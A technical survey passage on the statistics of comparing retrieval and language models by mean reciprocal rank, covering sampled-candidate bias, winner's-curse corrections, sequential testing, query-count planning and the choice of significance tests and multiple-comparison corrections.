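*Evaluation Metrics for Item Recommendation under Sampling* (Rendle, 2019) derives the same binomial formula for a different purpose. Many tests of recommendation systems save time by ranking the correct item against a random sample of about 100 wrong ones instead of the whole catalogue. If the correct item is in position r among N items, each sampled item ranks above it with probability q = (r − 1)/(N − 1). An item in 100th place out of 10,000 has a reciprocal rank of 0.01, but its expected reciprocal rank against 99 sampled items is 0.64.

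Sampling the candidates can reverse the order of two models. In Rendle's example, algorithm A ranks the correct item 100th on all five test cases. Algorithm C ranks it second once and between 212th and 5,342nd on the others. On the full catalogue, C has the higher MRR, 0.101 compared with 0.010 for A, but with 99 sampled items, A averages 0.630 and C averages 0.325. More test cases of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because sampling the candidates changes the true MRRs. In the competing-scores model, the stronger of two models has the higher MRR for every M, but only because both models' scores have the same spread.

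### Sensitivity along the scale

The same improvement in strength is easier to detect in some parts of the scale than in others. We can compare them fairly by measuring strength in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because one unit always multiplies the odds of a first place by the same factor. A small change in log-odds changes p by about p(1 − p) times that amount, so the slope of μ per unit of log-odds is μ′(p) × p(1 − p). Dividing this slope by σ gives the signal-to-noise ratio. If the correlation between the models is the same everywhere, the required number of queries is inversely proportional to the square of this ratio.

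| Chance p at each position | True MRR | σ | Slope per unit of log-odds | Slope/σ | Queries relative to p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.118 | 0.037 | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.256 | 0.281 | 0.156 | 0.55 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.319 | 0.193 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.948 | 0.156 | 0.048 | 0.31 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 37 |

The ratio of slope to noise is highest, at about 0.64, near p = 0.3, where the MRR is about 0.52. Near the ceiling, both shrink, but the slope shrinks faster. Moving from p = 0.50 to 0.52 raises the log-odds by 0.08. The same increase from p = 0.9 gives p = 0.907 and a true MRR gap of only 0.0037. With 1,000 queries and a correlation of 0.5, the probability of ranking the two models in the wrong order is 6.4% for the first step and 22% for the second. Reducing the second to 6.4% takes about 3,900 queries.

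In the competing-scores model, sensitivity also declines as MRR approaches 1, but less sharply. Going from an MRR of 0.46 to 0.95 multiplies the required number of queries by 2.6. The exact increase depends on how the ranks are distributed.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies the corresponding problem for tests of language models. It treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Clearly different models can look tied on a test that consists mostly of questions both nearly always get right. If 80% of the queries in an MRR test behave like the p = 0.9 case above and 20% like the p = 0.5 case, the harder 20% contribute half of the true gap.

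Sun and colleagues estimated question difficulties for 25 benchmarks and compared them with an even spread over the difficulty range. For ten benchmarks, the difficulties would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the range to match it. An even spread is only a default for when nobody knows which difficulties matter. If a search engine's users mostly type easy queries, a test set of mostly easy queries represents them correctly, and a small gap in MRR accurately reflects how little the models differ for those users.

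Their second result is that when a model improves only on questions in a narrow band of difficulty, a benchmark with no questions in that band may show no change in score. Running the same questions again can't reveal the improvement. They had a program rewrite existing questions to fill such gaps. Adding three questions per benchmark reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

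### Picking the best of many

With more than two models, the top entry is wrong if any rival happens to overtake the best model. The chance of this is at most the sum of the separate wrong-order probabilities, which gives what statisticians call a union bound:

P(top entry is not the best) ≤ Σⱼ Φ(−δⱼ√n/σ_D,ⱼ),

where δⱼ is the best model's true lead over rival j, and σ_D,ⱼ is the standard deviation of their paired difference.

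Suppose the best of ten models leads each of the other nine by 0.03, with the σ_D of the joint example for every pair. With 1,000 queries, the union bound on the chance that at least one of the nine scores higher than the best model is 9 × 0.96%, or 8.6%. If the models share the difficulty of each query but their remaining noise is independent, the actual chance is 6.0%. It is lower because a sample that is unfavorable to the best model often puts several others ahead of it at once, and the bound counts each of them separately. The best model comes first 50% of the time with 200 queries and 26% of the time with 50. In both cases the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

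The model most likely to come out ahead of the best one isn't always the second best. *STRABLE* gives an example in which one method is 0.05 behind the best and another is 0.20 behind. The method that is 0.20 behind does well on very different tables from the best method, so its σ_D is five times as large. Its gap is therefore smaller relative to the noise (0.20/5 = 0.04, compared with 0.05), and it comes out ahead of the best method more often than the closer one does. In a search test, a keyword-based program and a neural model may also have a large σ_D if each does well on queries that the other handles badly.

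Identifying the best model usually takes fewer queries than ranking all the models correctly, because the closest pair may be in the middle of the leaderboard, where its order doesn't affect first place. If the top two models are the closest pair, identifying the best one takes as many queries as ranking them all.

### The winner's score is too high

The model in first place is there partly because it is good and partly because the sampled queries happened to suit it. Its measured MRR is therefore too high on average, a bias known as the winner's curse, even though each model's MRR is an unbiased estimate on its own.

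For two models, the size of the bias has a simple formula. Let e be the standard error of the measured gap, σ_D/√n, and let η be the error in the measured gap, which is A's error minus B's. If A wins, the winner's error is B's error plus η. If B wins, it is just B's error. B's error averages zero over all tests, so the bias is the average of η, counting it as zero whenever B wins. For a normal curve, this gives

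bias = e × φ(δ/e).

In the joint example, the winner's MRR is too high by 0.020 on average with 50 queries and by 0.0003 with 1,000. For two equally good models, the bias is 0.4e, where e is the standard error of the difference between their MRRs. This bias shrinks only as 1/√n, where n is the number of queries, because either model may win no matter how large the test is.

The bias grows with the number of models compared. If k models are equally good and share the difficulty of each query, the bias is σ_D/√(2n) times the expected maximum of k independent standard normal values. That expected maximum is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With 1,000 queries and the σ_D from the joint example, the winner's MRR is too high on average by 0.005 with two models, 0.014 with ten and 0.023 with a hundred.

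Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias for 14 language-model benchmarks with a bootstrap that redraws fewer tasks than the original test contains. For each redrawn set, they ranked the models again and recorded how much the winner's new score exceeded its score on the full test. They then scaled the average excess down to match the size of the full test. The smaller sets are necessary because the measured gaps between models already contain noise, which an ordinary bootstrap would treat as real differences. In a smaller set, the new noise is large enough for closely matched models to change places freely.

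The estimated bias of the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. It exceeded 1 point on seven of the benchmarks and 3 points on both benchmarks with 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests 173 models on 500 software tasks, two models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. A robustness check gave somewhat larger corrections of 1.12 to 1.20 points, depending on how the bootstrap treated tasks from the same software repository. The formula for equal models gives a similar bias of 1.1 points for three models at 79.2% with a correlation of 0.5.

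A bias of 0.9 points is large compared with the usual margin of victory. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redrawn sets, and the third-place model in 26.4%. These shares probably understate the ranking's stability a little, because each redrawn set had only 268 tasks.

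To check the correction, Xu and colleagues ranked models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and scored the winner again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, it reduced the average bias from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error in a single simulated test fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction accounts for average luck and a particular winner may have been more or less lucky than average.

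According to Xu and colleagues, halving the bias takes about four times as many tasks if the leading models are exactly equal. If they differ slightly, the bias eventually falls faster, as the formula for two models shows. The method works for any scores between 0 and 1, including reciprocal ranks.

### Checking the ranking while the test is running

Evaluators often look at a leaderboard before the test is complete, and each look is another chance to see a wrong order. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times as results came in, using standard methods that give each model a range of possible ranks. These methods have a nominal 5% chance that any range is wrong. In 30% to 51% of the runs, depending on the method, at least one of the 200 checks gave a wrong range. Someone who stops the test as soon as the ranking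 looks clear is particularly likely to stop at one of these checks.

Their alternative keeps the chance of any false statement below 5% over all checks combined. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction λ of their current money on model A at every query. Each query multiplies the money by 1 + λD, where D is the paired difference. If the queries are a random sample and A is no better than B, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units is good evidence that A is better, no matter when or how often anyone checks. In the joint example, a gambler who stakes 12% each time typically needs about 1,240 queries to reach 20 units.

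For a full leaderboard, Khosravi and Huo list every possible ordering of the models, including ties. For each ordering, they average the money of all the gamblers whose bets should fail if that ordering is correct, and they discard the ordering once this average reaches 20 units. They then report only the comparisons that hold in every remaining ordering. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, so larger leaderboards need a shortcut, which may confirm fewer comparisons.

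The method works with any scores between 0 and 1 and any correlation between models. An evaluator can also drop a model early, for instance once it is certain to be outside the top three, and avoid running it on the remaining queries. But the list of models must be fixed in advance, and the queries must come in random order, because the guarantee no longer holds if the evaluator starts with the easy ones.

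## How many queries are needed?

The number of queries needed depends on the smallest gap that matters, the standard deviation of the paired difference (σ_D), and the purpose of the comparison. In the joint example, where σ_D is 0.405 and the true gap is 0.03, about 490 queries are enough to rank the two models correctly 95% of the time. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result requires about 1,430 queries.

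### The right order or a significant result

Someone who has to choose between two models, and loses nothing by switching, only needs the better one to score higher. The chance that it doesn't is Φ(−δ√n/σ_D). To lower this to ε, δ√n/σ_D must equal z_(1−ε), the point on the normal curve with a share of 1 − ε to its left. Solving for n gives

n = (z_(1−ε)σ_D/δ)².

For ε = 5%, z_(1−ε) is 1.645.

Someone who wants to claim publicly that A is better usually has to show a significant difference. At the 5% level, the measured gap must lie more than 1.96 standard errors from 0. Since the measured gap scatters around δ, the probability of this, known as the power, is

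power ≈ Φ(δ√n/σ_D − 1.96).

Φ(0.84) is 0.80, so 80% power requires δ√n/σ_D to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, and

n = (2.80σ_D/δ)².

This leaves out significant results in the wrong direction, which occur about once in a million tests of this size.

| True gap | Right order, 95% | Right order, 99% | Significant, 80% power | Significant, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 180 | 360 | 510 | 690 |
| 0.03 | 490 | 990 | 1,430 | 1,920 |
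| 0.01 | 4,440 | 8,880 | 12,860 | 17,200 |
| 0.005 | 17,800 | 35,500 | 51,400 | 68,900 |

Detecting a significant difference with 80% power takes about three times as many queries as ranking the two models correctly 95% of the time. In the joint example, the better model scores higher 95% of the time with 490 queries, but its lead is significant only 38% of the time. Reaching 80% power takes 1,430 queries, which also reduces the chance of a wrong order to 0.3%.

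Kotawala checked the formula for 80% power on three pairs of language models with gaps of 6 to 10 percentage points. For each pair, Kotawala drew 1,000 question sets from the real results, each of the size given by the formula. Depending on the pair, 79.6% to 82.7% of the sets showed a significant difference.

The formula also works fairly well when two models differ on only a few queries. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compares language-model agents on 60 tasks per benchmark. With an exact test, six changed tasks, all in the same direction, are the fewest that can reach significance. A method that fixes 5% of tasks on average and breaks none would pass this test only 7.9% of the time. Detecting that improvement with 80% power takes 157 tasks, and the formula gives 149.

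### The smallest gap a test set can resolve

Often the test set already exists, so n is fixed and the formulas can be solved for δ, the smallest true difference in MRR that the test set can reliably detect. This is δ = 2.80σ_D/√n for an 80% chance of a significant result, and δ = 1.645σ_D/√n for a 95% chance of putting the two models in the right order.

| Queries | Smallest gap, right order | Smallest gap, significant |
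|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.094 | 0.160 |
| 200 | 0.047 | 0.080 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.036 |
| 5,000 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Researchers have often recommended fixed numbers of queries without specifying the gap between models they should resolve, which helps explain why their advice differs. *A few good topics* (Guiver, Mizzaro and Robertson, 2009) lists several examples. In 1976, Sparck Jones and van Rijsbergen considered fewer than 75 queries of little use and 250 usually acceptable. In 2000, Buckley and Voorhees recommended at least 25 and preferably 50. With the σ_D of the joint example, 25 queries resolve a gap of 0.23, 75 resolve 0.13 and 250 resolve 0.07.

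If σ_D is unknown, one can instead use d, the share of queries on which the two models' scores differ. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *PolyRoute*, calculate the smallest detectable difference as 3.42√(d/n) for a test at the 1% level with 80% power. Their benchmark has 322 customer messages in 12 languages, which a model must send to the right department. It can't distinguish top systems that differ by less than about 4 percentage points, which corresponds to a d of about 4.4%. At the 5% level the constant is 2.80. For reciprocal ranks the formula is cautious because d overstates σ_D². In the joint example, with a d of 30%, it gives 0.048 for 1,000 queries instead of 0.036.

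### Finding σ_D before the test set exists

An evaluator with no data can use the largest possible σ_D. This is 1 for any two models, 0.71 if their scores aren't negatively correlated, and 0.5 if the correlation is at least 0.5. Detecting a gap of 0.03 with 80% power then takes at most 8,710, 4,360 or 2,180 queries, respectively.

Running both models on unlabelled queries can tighten the limit. If the two lists are identical down to the cut-off, D is 0, whatever the right answer is. If only the top results are the same, either both models score 1 or neither scores above 0.5, so D is at most 0.5 in size. Let s₁ be the share of queries with different top results, and s₂ the share with the same top result but different lists below it. Then

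σ_D² ≤ s₁ + s₂/4.

For example, if s₁ is 25% and s₂ is 45%, σ_D² is at most 0.36, and detecting a gap of 0.03 takes at most about 3,160 queries.

A labelled pilot gives an estimate of σ_D². The required n is proportional to σ_D², so a percentage error in the estimate becomes the same percentage error in n. With m pilot queries, the typical relative error is about √((κ − 1)/m), where κ is the mean fourth power of D − δ divided by σ_D⁴. In the joint example, κ is 4.8 because most differences are 0 and a few are close to 1 in size, so the typical error is about 39% with 25 pilot queries, 28% with 50 and 14% with 200.

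If a pilot of 50 queries underestimates the variance by this typical 28%, the evaluator will plan about 1,030 queries instead of 1,430, and the power will be 66% instead of 80%. Adding 30% to the number of queries calculated from a pilot of this size gives about an 80% chance that the test set will be large enough.

An evaluator who has a large older test set can find n by experiment, without estimating σ_D. Zhou, Moschitti and Class (2026), in *Rank-Deviation Quality*, did this with 12 ranking systems and 5,000 queries about places such as hotels and restaurants. They drew 300 random subsets at each of several sizes, tested all 66 pairs of systems on each subset, and recorded how often the difference was significant. The median pair reached 80% power at 350 to 1,000 queries, depending on the measure, but the measures did not include MRR. The method treats the gap on the full 5,000 queries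 as the true gap, so it is least reliable for the closest pairs.

### Topic set size design

*Topic set size design* (Sakai, 2015) turns sample-size calculation into a procedure for organisers who must build a test collection before seeing the systems it will evaluate. For two systems, the procedure works as follows.

1. Choose the significance level (usually 5%), the power (usually 80%) and the smallest gap worth detecting.
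2. Take the scores of many systems on an earlier test set for a similar task. Subtract each system's mean from its scores, square the results and add them all up. With m systems and n topics, divide by m(n − 1). This gives σ², the average variance of a single system's scores.
3. If there are several earlier test sets, average their variances, weighting each by its number of topics minus one.
4. Set σ_D² to 2σ².
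5. Calculate n = (2.80σ_D/δ)² + 1.92. The added 1.92 roughly corrects for having to estimate σ_D from the test itself.
6. Check the power for whole numbers near this n, and take the smallest that reaches 80%.

Of the measures Sakai examined for ordinary searches, normalised expected reciprocal rank (nERR) varied most. It accounts for how relevant each document is, and equals the reciprocal rank if there is only one relevant document. On the top ten results of two TREC news-search tasks, σ² was 0.121 for nERR and 0.084 for average precision. By Step 5, a gap of 0.05 therefore requires 7.85 × 0.241/0.05² + 1.92, or about 760 topics, with nERR and 527 with average precision. The table gives Sakai's numbers of topics for nERR.

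| Smallest gap | 2 systems | 10 systems | 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 760 | 1,503 | 3,892 |
| 0.10 | 192 | 376 | 973 |
| 0.15 | 87 | 168 | 433 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 95 | 244 |

For 10 and 100 systems, the gap is between the best system and the worst, and the test is an analysis of variance. A significant result shows that the systems aren't all equally good, but not which ones differ. Sakai notes that choosing a sample size for testing every pair is an open problem even in statistics.

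MRR can need more topics than these figures suggest. The model with an MRR of 0.553 has a σ² of 0.159, for which the procedure gives 1,000 topics at a gap of 0.05. But step 4 does not account for the correlation between the systems, and using the σ_D from the joint example gives only about 515 topics. Sakai deliberately chose the larger estimate to "err on the side of oversampling". The paper also gives a variance estimate that removes each topic's average difficulty, and twice that estimate is exactly the average σ_D² over all pairs of systems. This second estimate is the better choice when the future systems are known to resemble the earlier ones.

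The variety of systems in the earlier data can matter more than the number of topics. *On Estimating Variances for Topic Set Size Design* (Sakai and Shang, 2016) re-examines a competition in which systems had to reply to a new microblog post with a fitting old comment. The organisers had planned it using data from 225 topics but only five similar runs (a run is one system's set of results). When 16 teams then submitted 44 runs on 100 new topics, the variance of nERR was 0.087 instead of the estimated 0.064, and the variance of a measure that considers only the top result was 0.114 instead of 0.152.

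With all 44 runs, by contrast, 25 topics gave nearly the same variances as 100. The recommended size for ten systems and an nERR gap of 0.15 rose only from 121 topics to 125. A pilot with two models can't estimate variance this reliably, because it has only one list of differences, while the competition averaged the variances of 44 runs. The 25 topics also came from the same 100 used as the standard, so the agreement looks a little better than it would with a fresh pilot.

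Labelling depth affects how many relevance judgements these topics require. TREC assessors traditionally judged the top 100 documents of every run. Sakai found that with only the top ten judged, the variance of average precision rose from 0.047 to 0.063, while that of nERR stayed at 0.114. Detecting a gap of 0.10 in nERR therefore takes about 180 topics at either depth. Judging ten documents per run reduces the judgements per topic from 731 to about 96, and the total from roughly 130,000 to 17,000. MRR should behave similarly, because it also depends mostly on the first few results.

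### Planning with a measured gap

The δ in the formulas is a gap that would matter in practice, chosen in advance. People often use the gap they have just measured instead, which can lead them to plan for far too few queries. In a pilot of 50 queries from the joint example, the standard error of the gap is 0.057, almost twice the true gap of 0.03. Suppose the pilot shows a gap of 0.112, which is just significant. Using this figure as δ gives a plan for about 100 queries, but the power to detect the true gap with that many is 11%.

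The same substitution makes power calculations after a test uninformative. If the measured gap is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the calculated power is always 50%, and it is lower for any result that isn't significant. Kotawala divides the actual number of questions by the number required for the measured gap, and acknowledges that for one pair this ratio adds no information beyond the p-value. A comparison with a p-value of 0.049 has about half the questions it would need for 80% power. Of Kotawala's 40 comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 11 had too few questions by this measure, including all seven with gaps of up to 2 percentage points and none with a gap above 5 points.

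*Statistical Significance, Power, and Sample Sizes* (Sakai, 2016) also used measured effects, in a review of 1,055 information retrieval papers. Of the 862 that seemed to call for a significance test, only 133 reported enough to calculate power. For these, Sakai recommended sample sizes for future experiments based on the measured gap divided by σ_D. These sizes are probably too low for many repeat experiments, because researchers are more likely to publish large differences than small ones.

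### Many pairs, and tests in stages

A leaderboard of ten models has 45 pairs. If all ten are equally good and each pair is tested at the 5% level, a formula that Sakai quotes gives a 90% chance of at least one significant difference, assuming the 45 tests are independent. The tests share models, which lowers the chance to about 63% when the models' remaining noise is independent and equally large. The Bonferroni correction makes each test stricter by dividing the 5% level by the number of comparisons.

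A claim that a new model beats both of two baselines needs no correction for multiple tests. As Sakai explains, the claim requires both tests to be significant, so the extra test doesn't make a false claim more likely.

Adding queries until the result looks significant is another way of testing many times. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models after every 100 queries and stops at the first gap above 1.96 standard errors. By 1,000 queries, the chance of a false finding is 19%, compared with 5% for a single test. That chance approaches 100% if the evaluator keeps adding queries without limit.

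An evaluator who plans the stages beforehand can use a higher threshold that keeps the total risk at 5%. The table gives the corrected thresholds and the number of queries needed to detect a gap of 0.03 with 80% power in the joint example.

| Plan | Threshold, in standard errors | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, tested once | 1.96 | 1,430 |
| 9 pairs (neighbours among ten models) | 2.77 | 2,380 |
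| 45 pairs (all pairs of ten models) | 3.26 | 3,070 |
| 4,950 pairs (all pairs of 100 models) | 4.42 | 5,040 |
| One pair, five equal stages | 2.41 | up to 1,760 |
| One pair, ten equal stages | 2.56 | up to 1,860 |
| One pair, tested after every query | about 3.3 | about 3,100 |

The staged plans often finish early, when a clear lead appears. The last row uses Kotawala's estimate that a threshold valid at every moment multiplies the required number of queries by 2.15. This factor is for a test of about 12,000 questions and changes somewhat with test size.

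Extending a test set to improve the estimate of σ_D does much less harm. An evaluator can label 200 queries, estimate σ_D, calculate n for a δ fixed in advance, label the remaining queries and test once at the end. If the first 200 give a σ_D of 0.45, detecting a gap of 0.03 takes 1,760 queries, so the evaluator labels 1,560 more. This is safe enough because the spread of the differences gives little information about which model is ahead, whereas stopping when the measured gap is large favors samples where the gap is large by chance.

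### Getting by with fewer queries

Stratified sampling, which draws from each group of queries in proportion to its size, removes the variance between the groups' averages. In a paired comparison, these are averages of the gap between the two models, which tends to differ much less from group to group than the scores do. Suppose half the queries are short and half are long. If model A leads by 0.08 on short queries and trails by 0.02 on long ones, the variance between groups is 0.05² = 0.0025. That is 1.5% of σ_D², so stratifying reduces the 1,430 queries needed by about 20. For the MRR of a single model with a σ of 0.42 that scores 0.80 on short queries and 0.50 on long ones, stratifying reduces the number of queries needed by 13%.

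Evaluators can save far more by not labelling queries for which both models return identical lists, since D is known to be 0 there. If 40% of queries are like this, only about 860 of 1,430 random queries need labels. The average of D still estimates the MRR gap over all queries, as long as it includes the other 570 as zeros.

Removing tied queries from the average changes what the score measures. In the joint example, the models have the same reciprocal rank on 70% of queries. On the remaining 30%, A has an MRR of 0.70 and B has 0.60, so the gap grows from 0.03 to 0.10. The standard error grows by almost the same factor, so the gap remains about 2.8 standard errors. Removing ties also doesn't by itself reduce the number of queries that must be tested, since finding about 430 queries on which the models differ takes 1,430 random ones. The new scores describe only the queries on which these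 two models differ, and adding another model to the leaderboard changes which queries are kept.

Guiver and colleagues searched the results of 96 TREC runs on 50 topics for small subsets that reproduced the runs' average scores on all 50. The best subsets reached a correlation of 0.95 with six topics, compared with 22 for an average random subset and 41 for the worst. But they could identify those six only after they had results for all 50 topics, and they warn that some subsets may match by accident.

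Roitero, Culpepper and colleagues, in *Fewer Topics?*, repeated the search on larger collections, with up to 1,153 topics. They again found small subsets that ranked the runs almost as the full set did, though some significant differences disappeared. Choosing topics by hand is risky, because on the largest collection one of the worst subsets, with about 500 topics, gave a ranking that was uncorrelated with the full set's.

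## Which significance test suits reciprocal ranks, and may they be averaged at all?

The paired t-test is a good default for comparing two MRRs, and the randomisation test gives nearly the same results. The Wilcoxon and sign tests test different hypotheses, and their results can favour the model with the lower MRR. Some researchers object to averaging reciprocal ranks because nobody has shown that equal differences in score correspond to equal differences in usefulness.

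### Five tests on the same 50 queries

Suppose two models have the same reciprocal rank on 24 of 50 queries. On another 22, model A ranks the correct answer third and B ranks it fourth, so the paired difference D is 1/3 − 1/4, or 0.083. On the last 4, B ranks the answer first and A ranks it second, so D is −0.5. The differences add up to −0.167, so B's MRR is higher by 0.003.

Each test starts from a null hypothesis that the models don't differ in some respect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the measured one if that hypothesis is true.

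The t-test divides the average difference by its estimated standard error, here −0.0033/0.0217 = −0.15, and compares the result with Student's t distribution. The average has to be roughly normally distributed, but the individual differences don't.

The randomisation test, or permutation test, treats the labels "A" and "B" as interchangeable on every query. It flips the sign of each query's difference in reciprocal rank with probability 1/2, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the average is at least as far from 0 as the observed average. With 10,000 rounds, a p-value of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.002.

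The paired bootstrap redraws queries with replacement. The usual "shift" version subtracts the measured gap from each redrawn average gap, so that the results centre on 0, and then gets a p-value by counting in the same way as the randomisation test.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test drops differences of zero and numbers the rest from smallest to largest, ignoring sign. Equal differences share the average of their numbers, so each of the 22 small ones gets 11.5 and each of the 4 large ones gets 24.5. Model A's total is 253 and B's is 98. A difference of 0.5 is six times as large as one of 0.083 but counts only about twice as much.

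The sign test ignores size completely and counts the queries each model wins, 22 for A and 4 for B.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Model ahead | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-test | The mean difference is 0 | B | 0.88 |
| Randomisation | The labels are interchangeable on each query | B | 0.93 |
| Bootstrap, shifted | The mean difference is 0 | B | 0.91 |
| Wilcoxon | The differences are symmetric around 0 | A | 0.03 |
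| Sign | Each model is equally likely to win a query | A | 0.0005 |

The t-test shows no evidence of a gap in MRR, while the Wilcoxon test shows a significant advantage for A. Both results are correct because the tests address different hypotheses. A has many small wins and B has a few large ones, so the differences are clearly lopsided but nearly cancel in the mean.

Adding queries makes this disagreement worse. Suppose A wins by 0.083 on 48% of all queries in the population and loses by 0.5 on 8%, so that the true MRRs are equal. A typical Wilcoxon p-value is 0.02 with 50 queries and about 0.000002 with 200. Someone who reads the Wilcoxon test as a test of MRR will almost certainly report a gap that doesn't exist.

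If the model labels are interchangeable, the per-query differences must also be symmetric around zero, so the randomisation test's null hypothesis is stricter than equal means. But the test statistic is the average difference, so in large samples the test behaves like a test of the mean.

### How the tests perform on retrieval data

Smucker, Allan and Carterette (2009), in *Agreement Among Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*, compared the randomisation test, the t-test and the bootstrap on 18,820 pairs of TREC runs, using average precision. P-values from the randomisation test and the t-test typically differed by 0.007 with 50 topics and by 0.037 with 10. The bootstrap's p-values were systematically smaller than the t-test's, especially with few topics. In earlier work on 50 topics, they had found that the Wilcoxon and sign tests disagreed with these three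 tests and with each other.

Agreement doesn't show which test is right, because nobody knows which pairs of real systems are truly equal. Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, avoided this problem by simulating new topics. They fitted a distribution to each system's scores on real TREC topics, and a copula to each pair of systems. A copula describes how two quantities rise and fall together, separately from how each is distributed. Drawing from the fitted model gives paired scores on as many new topics as needed.

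To measure false alarms (Type I errors), they gave both systems the same score distribution but kept the fitted copula, so the true means were equal and every significant result was an error. They did this 1,667,000 times for each combination of five measures and three test sizes (25, 50 and 100 topics). To measure power, they shifted one distribution to create true differences between the means of 0.01 to 0.10. In total, they calculated more than 500 million p-values.

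With 50 topics and a 5% significance level, the t-test and the randomisation test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the bootstrap had 5.9%. At the 1% level, the bootstrap's rate was 1.4%. The bootstrap in effect divides by n instead of n − 1 when it estimates the variance, and it doesn't use the wider t distribution. These two small omissions explain its higher rates almost exactly, since for normal data they would produce rates of 5.8% and 1.4%.

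The Wilcoxon and sign tests gave too many false positives, and their rate rose with the number of topics, as in the invented population above. The Wilcoxon test and the bootstrap had slightly more power than the t-test, as one would expect from tests that produce too many significant results. The sign test had the least power. Urbano and colleagues recommend the t-test for means and the randomisation test for other statistics, and advise against the Wilcoxon test, the sign test and the bootstrap.

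Reciprocal rank was one of their five measures, and its results were much the same. The randomisation test was close to ideal, while the t-test was a little too cautious at very strict significance levels with few topics. But the scores came from ordinary TREC searches, in which a topic usually has many relevant documents, whereas test sets with one correct answer per query have more misses. The largest samples also had only 100 topics, though the t-test should only improve with more.

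### Significant in the wrong direction

A test can also correctly find that two models differ while the sample puts the wrong one ahead. Statisticians call this a Type III error. In the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, its probability is about

Φ(−1.96 − δ√n/σ_D).

The chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level favors the worse model can't exceed 2.5%, the value for a gap close to 0. In the simulations, this error rate reached about 2% for reciprocal rank or small topic sets. Reciprocal rank was the most error-prone measure because its differences vary most.

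These rates are shares of all tests. Readers mostly see significant results, and a much larger share of those can point the wrong way. With σ_D = 0.405 from the joint example, the normal formula gives the following.

| True gap | Queries | Significant, right direction | Significant, wrong direction | Wrong share of significant results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 3.7% | 1.6% | 31% |
| 0.03 | 50 | 7.5% | 0.7% | 8% |
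| 0.01 | 1,000 | 11.9% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.03 | 1,000 | 65% | under 0.001% | under 0.01% |

Urbano and colleagues give a corresponding figure for average precision, which is less noisy than reciprocal rank. With 50 topics and a true gap of 0.01, 7.3% of significant results favored the worse system. If the true gap is likely to be small, a significant result from a small test is therefore weak evidence even of which model is better.

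### Comparing many systems

The Bonferroni correction described earlier is the strictest common way to allow for testing many pairs. Suppose comparing five models gives ten p-values. The five smallest are 0.001, 0.0053, 0.010, 0.018 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05.

| Method | Rule | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Accept every p-value up to 0.05 | 5 |
| Bonferroni | Accept every p-value up to 0.05/10 | 1 |
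| Holm | Compare the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stop at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most 0.005 × j, and accept the j smallest | 4 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | The same, with every limit divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93 | 1 |

Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of even one false claim below 5%. With Holm, at least as many pairs are always significant as with Bonferroni, so simplicity is the only reason to prefer Bonferroni. The last two methods limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of significance claims that are false.

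In *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) tested these methods on simulated groups of 3, 5 and 10 systems with up to 50 topics. For each topic and each of 129 TREC-8 runs, they fitted a curve for the probability that a document at a given position is relevant. They simulated equally good systems by drawing several rankings from the same curves, and better or worse ones by changing the curves' parameters.

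Without correction, false alarms were far too frequent. Most corrected t-tests produced false alarms less often than the intended 5%, which is safe but reduces power. The Wilcoxon test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction came very close to 5% with 50 topics and had the most power of the corrected tests, so Otero and colleagues recommend it.

This contradicts the advice of Urbano and colleagues to stop using Wilcoxon, probably because the two simulations differ. In Otero and colleagues' simulation, two rankings drawn from the same curve are interchangeable, so their differences are symmetric and Wilcoxon's null hypothesis holds. Urbano and colleagues' simulation allows asymmetric differences with equal means, and Wilcoxon fails in that case. Otero and colleagues also compared power on 35 real runs with 687 topics, and Wilcoxon again did best. But they couldn't check false alarms there because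 they didn't know which pairs, if any, were truly equal, and a test that rejects too easily also shows high power. They report results for average precision and found the same trends for NDCG, but did not test reciprocal rank. For MRR, t-tests with Holm or Benjamini–Hochberg correction are the safer choice.

The randomised Tukey HSD test shuffles each query's scores among all the models, records the gap between the best and worst averages, and repeats this many times. A pair of models differs significantly if its measured gap is larger than about 95% of the recorded gaps. In the simulations, the test's false-alarm rate was almost exactly 5%, but with five or more systems it almost never detected all the differences between them.

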